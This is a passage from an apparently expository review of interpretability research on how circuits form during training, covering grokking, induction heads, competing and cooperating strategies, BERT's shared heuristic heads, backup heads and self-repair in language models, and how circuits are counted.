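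Most transplant experiments have used parts that had finished forming. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) tested transplants of embeddings and transformer layers from networks that had already grokked. Jeong and colleagues list *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) among works that transfer structure from such networks, in this case masks. A successful transplant shows that a finished part is useful in another network. Moving a half-formed circuit into a network with new random weights would reveal more, because it would test whether the circuit could have kept improving independently of the weights around it.

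*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that mixing a network's internal representations of different examples delayed grokking. The paper no longer calls its evidence "causal", because the mixing might also have altered gradients or the optimiser's internal estimates. According to the paper, no fully controlled causal test of any proposed mechanism for grokking is yet known.

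### What weight decay and small tasks leave out

Strong weight decay makes these contests look more decisive. In Ding and colleagues' default setting, it multiplies every weight by 0.995 at each step, so a weight that receives no other updates falls below 1% of its initial size within 1,000 steps. By then the gradients from the task had almost vanished, so weight decay caused much of the losing frequencies' later decline, rather than competition from the winning ones. More frequencies survived with weaker decay, and without any decay they all survived and the network failed to generalise.

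Nanda and colleagues' networks also didn't grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Other networks have grokked without regularisation, which Varma and colleagues acknowledge as a gap in their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits, but they don't test this. Where weight decay is weak, losing circuits might remain in the network or become useful for something else.

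These tasks are also unusual because the network sees a small dataset thousands of times. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, the delay between fitting and generalising disappeared. One compact circuit can solve the whole task, whereas a language model needs many circuits for skills such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic. Varma and colleagues note that their account requires circuits to either memorise or generalise, with nothing in between. If a task has many partial solutions, each slightly better than the last, training could move through them without one circuit obviously taking over from another.

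There are also few candidates, because addition modulo an odd prime p has only (p − 1)/2 frequencies. Extra neurons can supply more copies of a frequency and more starting phases, but they can't add new frequencies. These experiments therefore don't support the combinatorial version of the lottery explanation.

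## Circuits in transformers and language models: shared parts, backups and rivals

Several parts of a language model often contribute to the same skill. The parts researchers usually study are attention heads, which they can switch off in a trained model or hold fixed while the rest of the network trains. These experiments can show whether a model contains several solutions to one task, and whether those solutions are separate enough to count as candidates in a parallel search.

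### Two steps that need each other

An induction head continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the head makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word. It relies on a head in an earlier layer:

1. A previous-token head copies information about each word to the position after it, so the position of "Lovelace" now also carries the information that "Ada" came just before.
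2. At the second "Ada", the induction head finds the position whose copied information matches the current word, and copies "Lovelace" from there to the output.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, induction heads appear abruptly during training, and in-context learning improves sharply at the same time. In-context learning is the ability to use information in the prompt without any change to the weights.

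Neither head seems to lower the loss without the other, so it is unclear why gradient descent would build either one. A lottery explanation would be that some pair of heads happens to start out as a rough version of the whole circuit.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the puzzle in two-layer transformers with eight attention heads per layer. Each training sequence shows two handwritten characters with their labels, then repeats one character, whose label the network must predict. The labels change at random between sequences, so the network has to look up the answer in the sequence. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time, because the network had learnt only to pick one of the two labels shown. It then rose quickly to 99.99%.

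Singh and colleagues explain the delay with a toy model whose output is the product of three parts, a, b and c. This model is the three-factor candidate from the theory of small initial weights. If each part is a single number and the target is 1, a grows at the rate (1 − abc) × bc. When all three parts start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. Fixing c at its final value of 1 raises the rate to about 0.1, and fixing both b and c at 1 raises it to 0.9. Growth is slow at first because the other two parts are small, but it still happens because they are not zero. Gradient descent can therefore build the circuit from weak parts, without a nearly finished copy in the initial weights.

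To find the corresponding parts of the real circuit, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They fixed some of the circuit's steps in their ideal form throughout training and let the network learn the rest.

| Steps fixed in advance | How the network learnt the rest |
|---|---|
| Attention to the previous position | A plateau and sudden drop in loss, much as before |
| The whole first-layer step | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000 |
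| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a quick drop |
| The first-layer step and copying | A nearly smooth fall |
| Everything except copying | A smooth fall |

They conclude that three parts interact: the first-layer step, matching and copying. Each forms smoothly once the other two are in place. The experiments show which part causes a delay. Adding characters slowed matching, and adding labels slowed copying. The experiments don't reveal a fixed order in which the parts must form.

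The parts also have to fit each other. In another experiment, a new network received a finished first layer and had to learn only the second. It learnt much faster when the first layer came from a network that had started with the same weights as the new one than when it came from a different random start. All the first layers could do their job, but each encoded its results in a different format. Half of this circuit is therefore not a self-contained candidate, because how well it works depends on the network it is placed in.

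### Eight heads for one job

All eight heads in the second layer came to behave like induction heads to some degree. Head 3 emerged first and became the strongest. After training, the model was about 98% accurate with the other seven switched off, and also about 98% accurate with only Head 3 switched off.

Singh and colleagues then trained the network eight more times from the same initial weights, each time with a different second-layer head active and the other seven switched off throughout. Every head learnt the task almost perfectly, though later than the full network did, so the extra heads weren't needed to make success likely in this task. They did make training faster, but most of that gain came from the first extra head. Head 3 and any one other head learnt nearly as fast as all eight.

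Head 3 was also the fastest head when trained alone, which fits the idea of a race. But Head 1, the second to emerge in the full network, was the third slowest when trained alone. Independent searches would have finished in the same order in both settings, so the heads must have affected one another.

One possible reason is that later heads learn from the errors that Head 3 leaves, but Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. Head 3 alone failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences, and the other heads also tended to do worse than usual on them, perhaps because those sequences were harder. But when the researchers gave every head perfect attention and tested only its copying, two later heads made almost no mistakes on the labels that Head 3 copied worst.

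The heads also share inputs. Singh and colleagues traced six active routes from previous-token heads to induction heads, but these routes used only six heads, three in each layer. Counting each route as a separate candidate would therefore overstate the number of independent attempts, just as counting groups of neurons did in the XOR example.

### Rivals that help each other

Sharing parts matters more when the circuits compete. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, changed the character task so that two strategies could solve it. Each of 12,800 characters now had a permanent label, but the sequence still contained a labelled example of the character to be labelled. The network could look up the label beside that example, or recall the character's label from earlier training and choose that label if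 it appeared anywhere in the sequence.

A test with swapped labels distinguishes looking up a label in the context from recalling it from training. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y had 25. In the test, the model sees X with 25 and Y with 24, then has to label X. Looking up gives 25, and recall gives 24. Look-up dominated early in training, the two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and recall then took over.

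Although the two strategies competed, they used the same second layer. One replaced the other through a change in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous position and began attending to their own. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, the network's behaviour hardly changed, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the replacement stopped.

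The shared layer also led to cooperation between recall and look-up. A network trained on data that only look-up could solve learnt very slowly, although look-up had emerged quickly in the original network, whose data also allowed recall. Giving the new network the original's finished second layer removed most of the delay. That layer might have kept traces of the original network's look-up stage, so Singh and colleagues repeated the test with the second layer of a network trained on data that only recall could solve. This layer also helped look-up, but only if they took it between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Before that it wasn't ready, and afterwards it had probably become too specialised.

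Removing recall hindered look-up, whereas it would have had no effect if the strategies had been independent and would have helped if they had only competed. This differs from the competition between frequencies in modular addition, where a stronger rival usually made a frequency less likely to survive.

Singh and colleagues summarise the relationship in a small model:

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × |a|² × |d|²

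E₁ is the error of look-up, which has parts a, b and c, and E₂ is the error of recall, which has parts d, b and c. Improving b or c can reduce both errors. The last term penalises the network for having both a and d, because the first-layer heads can't fully do both jobs. The constant μ represents a lasting disadvantage of look-up. When look-up is perfect, E₁ is zero and the first term is μ × E₂, so improving recall still reduces this term. If μ is zero, improving recall no longer reduces it, and look-up should last.

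This gives a testable prediction. Look-up originally had to match two different drawings of the same character, which may have made it less accurate than recall. When the researchers used the same drawing both times, look-up persisted, as predicted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer. The researchers had designed their model to reproduce look-up's original rise and fall in the network, so its correct prediction about new data is better evidence for it than the resemblance between the two sets of curves.

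### A shortcut that becomes a foundation

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, tested the idea of competing subnetworks in BERT, a language model pretrained on general text. They trained it further to decide whether one sentence implies another. A model can get most examples right by checking whether the sentences share many words, but this shortcut fails on pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". BERT did well on ordinary examples early in this training and learnt to handle such exceptions much later, a delay that resembles grokking.

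The researchers searched the trained model for smaller subnetworks that gave the same answers as the full model, repeating the search from 12 random starts. With half the components removed, every subnetwork's accuracy was within three percentage points of the full model's on ordinary examples, but on one kind of exception it ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The model therefore contained many subnetworks that performed similarly on familiar data but differently elsewhere, as we would expect if training searched many sub-solutions in parallel.

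They weren't separate, though. Nine of BERT's 144 attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including the smallest ones, which relied on the shortcut almost completely. If each of 12 searches had kept a random 30% of the heads, the expected number of heads common to all of them would have been

144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.00008

The search favours any head needed to imitate the full model, so some overlap is unsurprising. But if the model had contained complete alternatives, different searches could have found subnetworks with no heads in common. Grosse and Backes's pruning masks overlapped only by chance, though they came from different training runs.

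The same nine heads were already present in the subnetworks just before the model began to handle exceptions. As the model improved, the smallest subnetwork that could match its performance on those exceptions grew sharply. Merrill and colleagues had found the opposite in their parity networks, where a small subnetwork replaced a large one.

Several of the nine heads attend to words that occur in both sentences, which is what the shortcut requires. Yet removing them harmed the model's handling of exceptions far more than its ordinary performance. Removing three of these heads individually reduced accuracy on examples with swapped subjects and objects by 16, 18 and 41 points. Removing all three together reduced it by 83 points, from 86.7% to 3.6%, while accuracy on ordinary examples fell by only 2.9 points. The later heads must have been using the output of the earlier ones. Bhaskar and colleagues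 conclude that the model built its better solution on top of the shortcut instead of switching to a rival. We would expect local search to proceed this way, with each improvement starting from what the network already has.

However, the experiment covers only the later training. On a second task, recognising questions with the same meaning, eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, and five of them were among the original nine. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads may have detected repeated words before the later training began. If so, the shared core came from pretraining, and this experiment can't show whether it won a competition during pretraining.

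### Backup heads

Removing a part from a trained language model sometimes does surprisingly little damage. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to". It identified a circuit of 26 heads that finds the name mentioned only once. Three of these heads, called name movers, copy that name to the output.

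When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers examined the eight most influential of these and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight had behaved much like name movers before the switch-off, but the others had not. One of those others seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

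Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a language model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. Removing a layer directly lowers the score, or logit, that the model gives its preferred next word. For layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of this drop. McGrath and colleagues speculate that gradient descent occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would make backups useful during training, but they have not tested this.

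Compensation can occur without a backup circuit. In the same model, some late layers normally lower the score of the preferred answer. When an attention layer stops raising that score, these late layers lower it less, which accounts for part of the recovery.

Even rescaling can look like repair. Before a transformer calculates its scores, it divides its internal signal by a number proportional to the signal's overall size. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that removing a head usually makes the signal smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Suppose the right word has a score of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes the divisor 2% smaller. The score then changes by about

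0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

More than half of the expected loss has disappeared, although no other head has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of the compensation they measured. They found compensation for the removal of single heads in several families of language models, but the amount varied greatly between passages. Sometimes the score rose after they removed a helpful head.

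Even real backups would be weak evidence of parallel search, because the finished model could look the same however they formed. Two heads that can do the same job may have competed from the beginning, or the second may have learnt from errors that remained after the first had formed. The second may also have learnt a different job that happens to be useful when the first is missing, which would fit the backup name movers that normally did something else. A lack of backups does not rule out earlier competition either, because training may have erased the losing candidates.

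### How many circuits are there?

Counting rival circuits also requires a rule for what makes something a single circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR on two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. Many different parts of this network could each reproduce its answers perfectly on their own. For a single part, they also found several incompatible descriptions of its steps, all of which passed the usual tests.

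To see how the rule affects the count in a simpler case, suppose three neurons do the same job and the network works as long as at least one of them remains.

| Rule for a circuit | Number of circuits |
|---|---|
| Any group of these neurons that gives the right answers | 7 |
| Any such group with nothing left to remove | 3 |
| A group that includes every neuron able to do the job | 1 |

Wang and colleagues propose the last rule because a circuit that omits the backups is misleading about what happens when a part fails. None of these counts is enough to show whether training searched in parallel. The three neurons represent three attempts if they developed separately, but only one if they moved together throughout training.

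Bhaskar and colleagues' subnetworks raise the same problem, because they look like many copies of one solution on ordinary examples but like many different solutions on the exceptions. A claim about how many candidates a model contains therefore has to specify both the rule and the data.

### The scale of the evidence

The most direct evidence about training comes from very small transformers. In both studies by Singh and colleagues, the networks whose parts they fixed or replaced during training had only two layers of attention heads and learnt artificial labelling tasks. In the 12-layer test, the researchers changed the data but did not alter the circuits themselves. Bhaskar and colleagues followed BERT only while it learnt a new task after pretraining. They found similar results in two other language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, but warn that models with 7 billion weights or more may learn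 to generalise differently.

The evidence from a 7-billion-weight model concerns backups in the finished network, so it doesn't show whether they competed during pretraining. Testing that would require researchers to follow the heads through saved versions of the model and, preferably, change some of them during training. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt that found signs that early strategies influence later ones in larger language models. Such observations can help to establish the order of events, but not whether a later circuit needed the earlier one. Clamping could test that directly. An ordinary training run in the 2024 experiments took about seven minutes on a laptop, and Singh and colleagues suggest that clamping might be computationally feasible in large models if the isolated parts learn quickly enough.
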